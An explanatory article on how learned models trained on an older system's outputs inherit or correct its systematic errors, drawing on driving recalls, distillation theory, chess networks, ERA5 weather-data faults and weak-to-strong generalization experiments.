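# How learned systems inherit the blind spots of the controllers that trained them

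## How an older system trains a new one, and what counts as a blind spot

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Often the examples come from an older system that already does the job, such as a person driving a car, a set of hand-written rules or a larger neural network. The older system is called the teacher and the new one the student. This arrangement takes few resources and usually works well, but whatever the teacher did counts as the right answer during training, even when it was a mistake.

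Some students copy their teacher's mistakes faithfully. Others become more accurate than their teacher, and a student can also fail where its teacher never did.

Builders could skip the teacher and train on ground truth, meaning the right answer or the real outcome, established without the teacher, but many tasks have very little of it. Nobody can write down the one correct steering angle for every moment of a trip. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists driving among the tasks that an expert can demonstrate but for which it is hard to define a reward, a numerical score of how well the machine is doing. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a similar reason for moving away from the company's older modular software, saying that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving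 systems are more similar than people think*).

Reinforcement learning is another way to learn without a teacher. The system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts. This trial and error is too dangerous for a car learning to handle oncoming traffic. Even where failure is harmless, learning this way is slow because it takes many tries, and demonstrations can reduce the number. Osa and colleagues cite theoretical work in which imitation can need exponentially fewer samples than trial and error.

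Sometimes a good system already exists but is too slow or too big. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that the expert may be an algorithm that needs a lot of time and memory to run, while a network trained on its answers is compact and fast. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes large teacher models that cannot run in a car in real time, and smaller student models that can.

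### The routes from old system to new

The oldest method, behaviour cloning, uses recordings of what the teacher observed and what it did. The student learns to map the observations to the actions by ordinary supervised learning. An early success was ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon network from 1988 that turned camera images into steering commands. It had a single hidden layer of five units and drove across North America.

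The same method now trains coding agents. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examines a student, SWE-agent-LM-32B, that learned from the recorded steps of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student learned all the types of action its teacher used, but its choices among them were less varied, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower than the teacher's.

When a new system learns from a teacher's recorded actions, the teacher's behaviour determines which situations are in the data. A builder can instead choose the inputs and have the teacher label them, for example by marking the pedestrians in ten thousand street scenes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a version of this in which the company extracts relevant stretches from its driving data, runs automatic labellers on them and retrains its models.

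A neural network also produces probabilities for the options it chooses between. At a crossroads, it may compute 80% for right and 20% for left before outputting "turn right", and training a student to match those probabilities is called distillation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the crossroads example to distinguish distillation from imitation, where the student receives only the hard label "right". (They use "teacher" for distillation and "expert" for imitation, but Osa and colleagues call human demonstrators teachers too.) Language models can be distilled using the teacher's probabilities for each next fragment of text, or using only text that the teacher wrote.

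Finally, a model can be its own teacher by labeling new data or generating new text, then training on the result as if it were ground truth. These labels are called pseudo-labels.

Real systems combine these routes. Waymo used to rely heavily on records of human driving, but its autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in the autonomous logs. Waymo then generates better behaviour for those moments and trains the driving model on it.

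### Five sources of error

Suppose a student car does the wrong thing. The error could have come from several places, and the repair depends on which.

Random error differs from one similar case to the next. For example, a human teacher might brake slightly early at one red light and slightly late at the next, when nothing in the scene would predict the difference.

A systematic error is a mistake that the teacher makes consistently on an identifiable kind of input. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. Every recalled car had the fault. In November, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars after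 robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If a student learned from the uncorrected logs of such a fleet, its training data would repeatedly show the same wrong action at closed ramps, with nothing to mark it as wrong.

The training data may also not show what to do in some situations. Such omissions are gaps in coverage, the range of situations and actions that appear in the data. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learns to drive in a simulator with no ambulances or fire engines. Near a real ambulance, it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. Osa and colleagues treat such gaps as normal, because demonstrating every situation would be impractical and a student's small mistakes can lead it into situations that no one demonstrated.

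A different problem arises when the teacher and the student cannot see the same things. Suppose a human driver swings wide around a pothole that is too faint for the car's camera to pick up. The recording shows a car swerving on a smooth road, so the student may learn to swerve on smooth roads even though the driver did nothing wrong. Osa and colleagues describe a similar case in which a robot copies a person's detour around an obstacle it cannot observe, then keeps making the detour when there is no obstacle.

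The teacher may also have the wrong goal. Many people drive above the speed limit to keep pace with traffic. If the builder wants a car that obeys the limit, these drivers teach it the wrong behaviour, however skilful and consistent they are. Tesla's *Article 39*, part of its case for European approval, describes a driver-assistance network that learns to imitate good human driving. In it, Tesla also requests permission for the system to exceed the detected limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. Tesla does not attribute the speeding to imitation, and it regards the behaviour as appropriate. Its evidence is that, in 708 sampled stretches above the limit, the system stayed at or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98% of high-speed cases. This compares the system with other drivers, so it justifies the speeding only if one already accepts their speed as the goal.

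When a car drives into a closed ramp, it can be hard to tell from the outside whether it learned from bad examples, had no examples of closed ramps, or learned through sensors that could not make out the sign. A recall confirms the failure without identifying its cause.

### What makes an error a blind spot

A blind spot is a kind of situation in which a system is consistently wrong, or has no experience, and gives no sign of it. A car that stops and calls for help at every closed ramp is limited, but it has no blind spot there because it signals the problem. Random errors, however large, are not blind spots because they are not tied to a particular kind of situation.

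Ramakrishnan and colleagues give a narrower, formal definition of a blind spot for agents that learn in a simulator. The agent works with a simplified description of the world, so many real situations look identical to it. A simplified situation is a blind spot if the action the agent has learned for it is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations it represents.

One bad outcome proves that *s* is a blind spot, but no number of good outcomes proves that it isn't. An agent that has driven safely past a thousand white vans may still fail when the white van is an ambulance. More practice in the same simulator does not help, because the agent still cannot distinguish the two cases. Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a method for finding blind spots, which they assume do not occur at random and are correlated with features the agent can detect, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

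Their definition concerns missing information, but blind spots can also come from wrong answers in the training data. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) describes an attempt to create such blind spots on purpose. The researchers mislabelled every training image of a chosen kind, such as those showing elephants with people, and checked whether the resulting model did worse on images of that kind. The model learned all the intended blind spots in 65 of 90 setups, so consistently wrong labels usually, but not always, produce blind spots.

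### Counting what the student keeps

Three quantities describe how a student compares with its teacher. Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right, judged against ground truth. Fidelity is how often the student's output matches the teacher's, right or wrong. The inheritance rate is the share of the teacher's errors on which the student gives the same wrong answer.

Take 1,000 road scenes, of which the teacher gets 100 wrong.

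| What happens | Cases | Student correct | Student matches teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both are right | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| Teacher right, student wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher wrong, student repeats the error | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Teacher wrong, student right | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Teacher wrong, student wrong in a new way | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 905 | 950 |

The student is more accurate than its teacher, at 90.5% against 90%, and its fidelity is 95%. It still repeats 70 of the teacher's 100 errors, an inheritance rate of 70%, and those 70 make up most of its own 95 errors.

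All of the improvement comes from disagreement: 25 corrections, less 20 new mistakes. A student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* The same logic holds when the outputs are numbers, such as steering angles. Write *y* for the true value, *t* for the teacher's output and *s* for the student's. Averaged over cases,

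$$\overline{(s-y)^2} = \overline{(t-y)^2} + \overline{(s-t)^2} + 2\,\overline{(t-y)(s-t)}$$

The left side is the student's error. The right side contains the teacher's error, the imitation error, and a term for how the two align. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses the gap between imitation and the true task in these terms. When imitation is perfect, *s* equals *t*, the last two terms vanish, and the student's error equals the teacher's. To do better, the student has to depart from the teacher toward the truth, by enough that the last term outweighs the one before it.

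Higher fidelity to the teacher does not always make a student more accurate. Stanton and colleagues trained an image classifier to copy another of identical design. As they gave it more data to copy from, its fidelity rose but its accuracy fell. With a stronger teacher that combined three networks, both rose. Later results are also mixed. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between agreement and performance in language models, while *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong correlation between fidelity and the gain from distillation, which is especially relevant on small datasets.

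The inheritance rate can overstate the teacher's influence, because some cases are hard enough that a student trained without the teacher would get them wrong too. Any test for inherited errors therefore needs such a student for comparison. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained small networks to recognise which sprays of particles in a collider come from top quarks. Their strongest teacher wrongly accepted roughly 310 of some 200,000 background sprays. A student distilled from it accepted 235 of the same ones, an inheritance rate of about three quarters. But the same network trained with no teacher accepted 211 of them, so only the difference, 24 sprays, is due to the teacher. On the background that the teacher correctly rejected, distillation cut the student's errors from 303 to 100.

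The rate can also be zero, at least for a while. In one experiment in *ErrOPD* (2026), a language-model teacher wrote a particular false item ID in 148 of 800 samples. After 42 training steps, students trained with two different objectives had not produced it once in 2,400 samples each.

All of this depends on having ground truth to score against. If the builder has none and lets the teacher label the test set, the student in the 1,000-scene example scores 95%, which is just its fidelity. Its 25 corrections count as mistakes, and the 70 errors it inherited count as right answers. The teacher scores 100%, while a system that is correct on every scene scores 90%, the lowest of the three.

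Waymo warns of a similar problem, writing that without a discerning Critic, its driving model risks "grading its own homework." A separate Critic helps, but Waymo builds the Critic and the driving model from the same underlying model, so a mistake they share could go unnoticed until a rider or regulator catches it.

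## Random mistakes average out, consistent ones are copied

If a student has unlimited examples from its teacher and enough capacity to fit them, what it learns depends on the rule used to score its answers in training.

Most classifiers and language models train on cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the teacher's answer. Write *q(y|x)* for how often the teacher gives answer *y* to input *x*, and *p(y|x)* for the student's probability. The average penalty on *x* is

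$$-\sum_y q(y|x)\log p(y|x) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

*H(q)* is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which the student cannot change. The KL term measures the mismatch between the two distributions. It is never negative and reaches zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the ideal student reproduces the teacher's label frequencies, including its mistakes. If the teacher brakes in 80% of similar scenes, the ideal student gives braking a probability of 80%.

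The builder still has to decide how the student turns those probabilities into actions. The student can sample from them and brake four times in five, or always take the most likely action and brake every time.

For numbers such as steering angles the usual penalty is squared error. With *t* for the teacher's output, *s* for the student's and a bar for the average,

$$\mathbb{E}[(t-s)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(t) + (\bar t - s)^2$$

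and the best *s* is the teacher's mean. If drivers take a bend at anything from 9 to 11 degrees, averaging 10, the student steers 10. That is usually an improvement. It is a disaster if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right.

### From 23% error to 5%

Suppose a teacher answers "stop" or "go" for each scene. Ordinary scenes make up 95% of the total, and the teacher gets a random 20% of them wrong. The other 5% are closed ramps, where it wrongly answers "go" 80% of the time. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 23%.

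| | Error on ordinary scenes | Error at closed ramps | Overall error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teacher | 20% | 80% | 23% |
| Student that samples | 20% | 80% | 23% |
| Student that takes the most likely answer | 0% | 100% | 5% |

The student in the last row is far more accurate overall than its teacher, but it gets none of the closed ramps right, while the teacher got one in five.

In 1,000 scenes the teacher makes 230 errors, 40 of them at closed ramps. The student makes 50 errors, all at closed ramps. It repeats the teacher's 40 and adds 10 in scenes where the teacher happened to be right. Its inheritance rate is 17% overall and 100% at closed ramps, so a builder who checked only the overall rate would be reassured. The student's confidence doesn't reveal the problem either, because it puts 80% on its chosen answer both in ordinary scenes and at closed ramps.

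The switch happens at one half. If the teacher were wrong at 45% of closed ramps, the student would get every ramp right, and at 55% it would get every one wrong. (This assumes that the student can tell closed ramps from other scenes, which depends on what it is able to represent.)

Real students have limited data. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved what happens when a student trains on faulty labels as if they were correct. Their central quantity, relative signal strength, compares the lead of the right answer in the faulty labels with its lead in the truth. With two possible answers it is

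$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x)-\tfrac12}{\eta(x)-\tfrac12},\,0\right\}$$

where *η* is the true probability of "stop" and *η̃* is how often the teacher says it. In an ordinary scene where "stop" is certainly right, this comes to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. At a closed ramp the teacher says "stop" only 20% of the time, the fraction is negative, and the signal strength is zero.

Suppose the signal strength exceeds some level *κ* on all but a share *ε* of inputs. Then the student's expected error, beyond the unavoidable minimum, is at most

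$$\varepsilon + \tilde{\mathcal{O}}\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of examples and *V* measures how flexible the student is. More data shrinks the second term but not *ε*, which is 5% in the ramp example. A student with a noisier teacher also needs more data. If the teacher were wrong on 45% of ordinary scenes instead of 20%, the signal strength there would fall from 0.6 to 0.1, and the bound would require 36 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

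A cleverer training method could not do much better with only the teacher's labels. When there are two possible answers, Zhu and colleagues' lower bound on the error rate is *ε*/2 plus a term that shrinks with more data. In the example, the bound falls toward 2.5%, the error rate of someone who knew exactly which scenes were closed ramps and tossed a coin at each.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) compares the two kinds of error directly. The researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to 10 digits, then extended it to longer numbers by training it on its own answers. At 19 digits, they compared training on the network's answers with training on correct answers, some of which they had replaced with random numbers. When a similar share of the answers was correct, and the dataset size and number of training steps were the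 same, the network's own mistakes did more harm than the random ones.

Extra data is similarly limited in what it can fix when language models write the labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) trained small text classifiers on labels from a larger language model. On IMDB film reviews, this reduced accuracy by almost nothing. On a harder task with several e-commerce categories, labels from a 3-billion-parameter model cut accuracy from 96.26% to 66.05%. On two other datasets, the failures were systematic and fell on the rare classes, much as we would expect from the ramp example. Accuracy also levelled off earlier than with correct labels as the training set grew. The classifiers' predictions varied a good deal between training runs, even when a larger model wrote the labels. This fits the averaging account less well, since the predictions should have converged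 with unlimited data.

### Chess programs that outplay the people they copy

A student can learn from many teachers at once, and then it has their disagreements to average over as well. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when such a student can beat the best of them. In their model, *k* experts each have an equal chance of labelling any given input, and a reward function scores each answer. A student with unlimited data learns the average of the experts' answer distributions. Expected reward is linear in those distributions, so

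$$R(\text{student}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

A student that samples from what it learned performs like an average of its experts, so it never beats the best one (Proposition 1).

Lowering the temperature, *τ*, reduces random mistakes by making the student favour its likelier answers more strongly. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales. At *τ* = 1 the probabilities don't change, and near zero the student almost always gives its top answer. In the ramp example, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the error on ordinary scenes from 20% to 5.9% but raises it at closed ramps from 80% to 94.1%, bringing the total error to 10.3%.

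In Proposition 2, Zhang and colleagues state that a student beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it beats that expert when always giving its top answer. They then describe two situations where the student succeeds this way.

Proposition 3, the simpler one, covers a single expert who guesses at random some of the time and is otherwise right. The random share can be very large. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the expert guesses 90% of the time. The right answer still appears in 19% of the labels and each wrong one in only 9%, so a student that takes the most frequent label is always right, even though its teacher is right only 19% of the time. Proposition 4 covers several experts, each reliable on a different part of the inputs and guessing elsewhere. The guesses are spread across all the answers while the informed labels all fall on the right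 one, so the student does well on every part.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter networks on the written moves of games from Lichess, a free chess site, without giving them the board or the rules. One network learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. They then estimated each network's strength from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

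At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the highest rating in its training data.

The gains were concentrated in certain positions. In games by the 1000 network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but sometimes by more than 5. This is as expected if weak players usually move sensibly but sometimes blunder, each in their own way.

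Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 network's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may play roughly like a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player with noise added. In their data, the moves that players chose in the same position did vary less as the rating cap rose. But they could measure this only in positions that recurred, which excludes most of the middle game.

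An older experiment gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Maia is a set of nine chess networks which, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), each learned from 12 million human games in one rating band between 1100 and 1900. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the version trained on 1100-rated players a Lichess blitz rating of 1487. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* states that every version plays above its band, including those trained on players rated 1500 and 1900. Averaging therefore still seems to help when the players are stronger. Maia receives the board position as input, so Zhang and colleagues' network may have stalled near 1500 because it is hard to play from only a list of moves, however diverse the training data.

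The Maia team compares playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The team adds that Maia still makes many human-like blunders. If most players at a level fall for the same trap, the losing move is the most popular one, so Maia plays it too.

### When the experts share a mistake

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the cancelling of mistakes "skill denoising" and states that it requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated.

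The test used invented facts about fictional people and places, so the student, a small language model, could not have seen them before. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the student answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, however, its accuracy stayed close to the individual experts'.

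About 20 of the 100 experts answer a question correctly, and the other 80 scatter over many wrong answers, so the right answer gets the most votes. The teacher at the closed ramps was also right 20% of the time, but its wrong answers were all "go", so the student copied the mistake. A teacher's error rate is therefore little help in predicting what the student will inherit unless we also know whether the wrong answers agree. The same is true when a model answers a question repeatedly and picks its most common answer.

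Abreu and colleagues doubt that errors are often uncorrelated in practice, because people outside a field tend to share misconceptions about it. A student can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers comment on law more than chemists do, so the training text on law leans toward correct answers even if most chemists have the same wrong idea. The taxonomy calls this skill selection. It escapes Proposition 1 because the experts no longer have an equal chance of labelling each input. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues derive a necessary condition:

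$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

Here *r* is an expert's expected reward on input *x*, and *g* is the probability that the example came from that expert. In words, the expert who is better on a topic has to supply more of the examples about it.

The taxonomy's remaining route, skill generalization, concerns questions that no single expert could answer. If one source gives the town where a person was born and another gives the country that town is in, a student may combine the two facts. This adds knowledge, but it does not correct an error that all the sources share.

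### A weather record with intermittent and lasting errors

Weather forecasting is a test case outside games and invented facts. Most AI forecasting models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1950 made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5, the teacher in this case, blends observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model, and some of its errors are known.

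In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) describe a fault in ERA5 that they found by accident while studying the mistakes of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting model. On about 7% of dates, GraphCast's 06:00 UTC temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5 K colder than ERA5's, because ERA5's were too warm. Some Ethiopian weather stations often skip the 06:00 UTC report and send one at 09:00 UTC, when it is noon in Ethiopia and much warmer. ERA5's software treats this late reading as if it were taken at 06:00. A quality check usually rejects it for being too far from the forecast, but occasionally a reading passes and makes ERA5 too warm across an area about 1,000 km wide.

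GraphCast trained on decades of these false jumps and mostly does not reproduce them. It did not need to recognise them as false. GraphCast minimises squared error, so if it could not predict which days would have a jump, its best answer was the mean. With a true temperature *T* and a jump of 5 K on 7% of days, that is

$$0.93\,T + 0.07\,(T+5) = T + 0.35$$

The student would be 0.35 K too warm every day but never 5 K too warm. A student that output the most common temperature would avoid this small bias too, since 93% of days have no jump.

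On days without a jump, Christensen and colleagues measured a warm bias of 0.14 K over the region, less than half the predicted hedge of 0.35 K. That prediction is an upper figure because it uses the jump at its largest, 5 K. Averaged over the region, the jump is typically about 3 K, which lowers the prediction to 0.21 K. The jumps were also rarer in parts of the training period. Christensen and colleagues found them on 8.0% of dates in 1980, 3.6% in 1990, 0.5% in 2000, 2.7% in 2010 and 7.2% in 2014–16, a simple average of 4.4%. With that average and a 3 K jump, the predicted bias is 0.13 K, close to the measured value.

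The match is suggestive at best. Five sampled periods are few for estimating an average over nearly four decades, and the bias may have nothing to do with the jumps. The bias is warmer than in 98.8% of land areas of the same size, but biases of 0.14 K, warm or cold, are common. Christensen and colleagues also see a hint that GraphCast partly identifies the bad data. The jumps are more likely on days when the temperature varies less between day and night, so a model that copied every predictable feature of ERA5 would have learned to predict more warmth on those days.

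The jumps can also enter through the input, because GraphCast starts each forecast from ERA5's estimate of the current weather. When that estimate contained a jump of about 3 K, the forecast for six hours later was only about 0.1 K colder than usual.

A learned model can't average out errors that persist throughout its training data. In *GraphCast faithfully reproduces ERA5 near-surface wind speed at Antarctic stations*, Guk reports that ERA5's winds there differ substantially from the stations' measurements. GraphCast, which was trained on ERA5, reproduced these wrong winds, even though it had smoothed out ERA5's jumps over Ethiopia.

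Comparisons with Indian measurements give similar but less clear evidence. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, checked seven AI weather models against 458 ground stations and found errors 15–45% larger than against ERA5. Part of that gap would appear even for a perfect model, because a station measures one spot and a model predicts the average over a grid square. Rainfall forecasts from GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, also correlated more strongly with ERA5's rainfall than with the rain gauges, even though ERA5 takes in no rainfall measurements from India. This result is harder to explain by the difference between a single spot and a grid average.

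The cleanest test would be to correct a lasting error in the teacher, retrain the student and see what changes. This can be attempted with ERA5, whose lower stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, is too cold from 2000 to 2006. *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* (Simmons, Soci and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the physics-based model inside ERA5, which runs cold at that height. The settings for those years gave weather-balloon readings too little influence to correct it. The software then calibrated satellites against the cold model and wrongly treated their readings as too warm. ECMWF reran the seven years with better settings and released the result as ERA5.1.

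Tao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings*, retrained their model, FM-Cast, with ERA5.1 in place of ERA5 for those years. FM-Cast predicts when the ring of strong winds around the winter pole will collapse. Across 18 collapses, some forecasts changed noticeably, often toward a stronger ring of winds or a later collapse, but the forecasts did not improve overall.

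This does not show that the cold bias was harmless, or that FM-Cast failed to learn it. Tao and colleagues scored the winds at a height of roughly 30 km, where ERA5 and ERA5.1 are nearly identical, so the test could not detect a copied temperature error lower down. They also point out that mixing two versions of the record may have introduced jumps, and that the model had only 21 to 23 collapses to learn from. For seven of the 18 events, they held out 1998–2004 for testing, so that version of the model could learn from only two corrected years, 2005 and 2006.

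## Which consistent errors a student can absorb

The student in the closed-ramp example copied its teacher's mistake because it could tell closed ramps from other scenes. Suppose another student cannot tell a closed ramp from any other barrier across the road. If the teacher stops at the other barriers, and they are more common than closed ramps, this student will stop at closed ramps too. It avoids the teacher's mistake because it cannot treat closed ramps differently from other barriers.

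The same thing happens when the output is a number. Suppose the right speed falls linearly as bends get sharper, and the student can only fit straight lines. Gentle, medium and sharp bends are equally common and evenly spaced in sharpness. One teacher takes gentle and sharp bends 3 km/h too fast and medium bends 6 km/h too slow. Another takes every bend about 4.2 km/h too fast. Each teacher's errors are consistent, and both teachers have a mean squared error of 18.

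The best-fitting straight line through the first teacher's speeds is exactly the correct line, because shifting or tilting a line cannot reproduce errors that go up, down and up again. The second teacher's speeds are all off by the same amount, so the student copies the whole error.

### Splitting the teacher's error in two

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact rule for students that combine fixed features using adjustable weights, as when a builder trains only the last layer of a network. The simplest version assumes squared error and unlimited examples.

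We can picture each function of the input as an arrow whose squared length is the function's mean square over all inputs. Two arrows are perpendicular if the product of their functions averages to zero. The functions that the student can produce form a flat surface in this space, and training finds the point on the surface closest to the teacher.

Let *f* be the truth and *g* = *f* + *e* the teacher, so *e* is the teacher's error. Write *P* for the part of any function that lies on the surface and *Q* for the remainder, which is perpendicular to it. The student learns

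$$Pg = Pf + Pe$$

where *Pe* is the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent. Since *f* = *Pf* + *Qf*, subtracting the truth leaves

$$Pg - f = Pe - Qf$$

These two terms are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the student's mean squared error, or risk, is

$$\|Pg - f\|^2 = A + \|Pe\|^2, \qquad A = \|Qf\|^2$$

*A* is the student's floor, the error it would have even with perfect labels. The teacher's own risk is ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qe*‖², and subtracting the student's risk from it gives the student's gain:

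$$\text{gain} = \|Qe\|^2 - A$$

In the bend example the truth was a straight line, so *A* was zero. The first teacher's error was entirely *Qe*, and the second's was entirely *Pe*.

Extra features lower *A* because they let the student represent more of the truth, but they also let it represent more of the teacher's error. A student that can represent everything has *A* = 0 and *Qe* = 0, so it reproduces the teacher exactly and its gain is zero.

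### Equal teachers, unequal students

Li and Cai illustrate the rule with a two-dimensional space in which the student can represent one direction but not the other. The floor *A* is 2. In both cases, the teachers' squared error averages 5, the sum of a component of 4 and a component of 1.

| Where the large component lies | Represented error | Filtered error | Student's risk | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
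| Outside what the student can represent | 1 | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | +2 |
| Inside what the student can represent | 4 | 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 | −1 |

A builder who knew only the teachers' accuracy could not tell whether training the student would help, even after running the teacher and the student on millions of unlabelled inputs. The builder would see every place where the student fails to follow the teacher, but that gap, *Qg* = *Qf* + *Qe*, mixes the part of the truth that the student cannot represent with the part of the teacher's error that it cannot represent.

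In a second example of theirs, *u*, *z* and *v* are three features of a scene, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The teacher outputs 2*u* + *z* + *v*, so the student learns 2*u* + *z*.

If the truth is *u*/2 + *v*, the teacher's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the truth is −*u*/2 − *v*, the teacher's is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. In both cases the student dropped *v* from the teacher's answer, which increased the error in the first case and reduced it in the second. The builder can't tell the two cases apart without labels.

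The part the student dropped, *q*, is the teacher's output minus the student's. For this kind of student, the gain is the average of *q*² minus twice the average of *f* times *q*. The builder can measure the first average on unlabelled data. The second depends on the truth, *f*, but it is only one number, so the builder can estimate it from a modest set of ground-truth labels.

A teacher's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to its value for a particular student. A teacher with a large error that the student filters out can be better than a more accurate one whose errors the student can represent. Among simulated teachers, Li and Cai found a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and value to the student when errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when errors had structure. All their experiments are synthetic, so they leave open how large the mismatch is in practice.

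The clean split also depends on the student having no bias of its own. Many training methods shrink the student's outputs toward zero to avoid overfitting. Li and Cai describe a student that outputs half of whatever value it is taught. If the correct value is 1, the student outputs 0.5 when a perfect teacher trains it, but correctly outputs 1 when its teacher outputs 2.

### Language models that outperform their supervisors

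Large neural networks do not fit this picture neatly, because they can represent almost any pattern of mistakes. Yet they too can become more accurate than the teacher whose labels they learn from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration. The OpenAI team wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they had a small model supervise a large one as a stand-in.

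They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on ground truth and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels. Finally, for comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on ground truth. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

where the ceiling is the large model trained on ground truth. In one of their image experiments the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or 41.5%.

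The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The results varied a lot by task:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
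| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

In chess it helped to go in smaller steps, with each model labelling examples for a slightly larger one.

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to pretraining. A large model may already be able to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. But the pretraining text was written by people, many of them better at these tasks than the small supervisor, which may have made the gains artificially easy to get. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students had never received labels for any classification task.

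To discourage imitation of the supervisor's mistakes, they also tried adding a confidence loss. It trains the student toward a blend,

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)$$

where *f_w* is the supervisor's probability and *f̂* is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight *α* rises early in training to between 0.5 and 0.75. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this increased the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training.

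### What those students copied

Burns and colleagues expect that plain training on unlimited data would end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and no recovery. They saw signs of this even with limited data. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Finding that moment requires ground truth, so the result helps diagnose the problem but doesn't provide a usable method for fixing it.

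The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes.

Larger students, however, repeated fewer of those mistakes. If capacity alone determined what a student inherits, they would have repeated more, because a larger network can represent more of its supervisor's errors. But the errors of a small language model seem hard to learn in a short fine-tuning run, while the real task is easy for a model that has already partly learned it.

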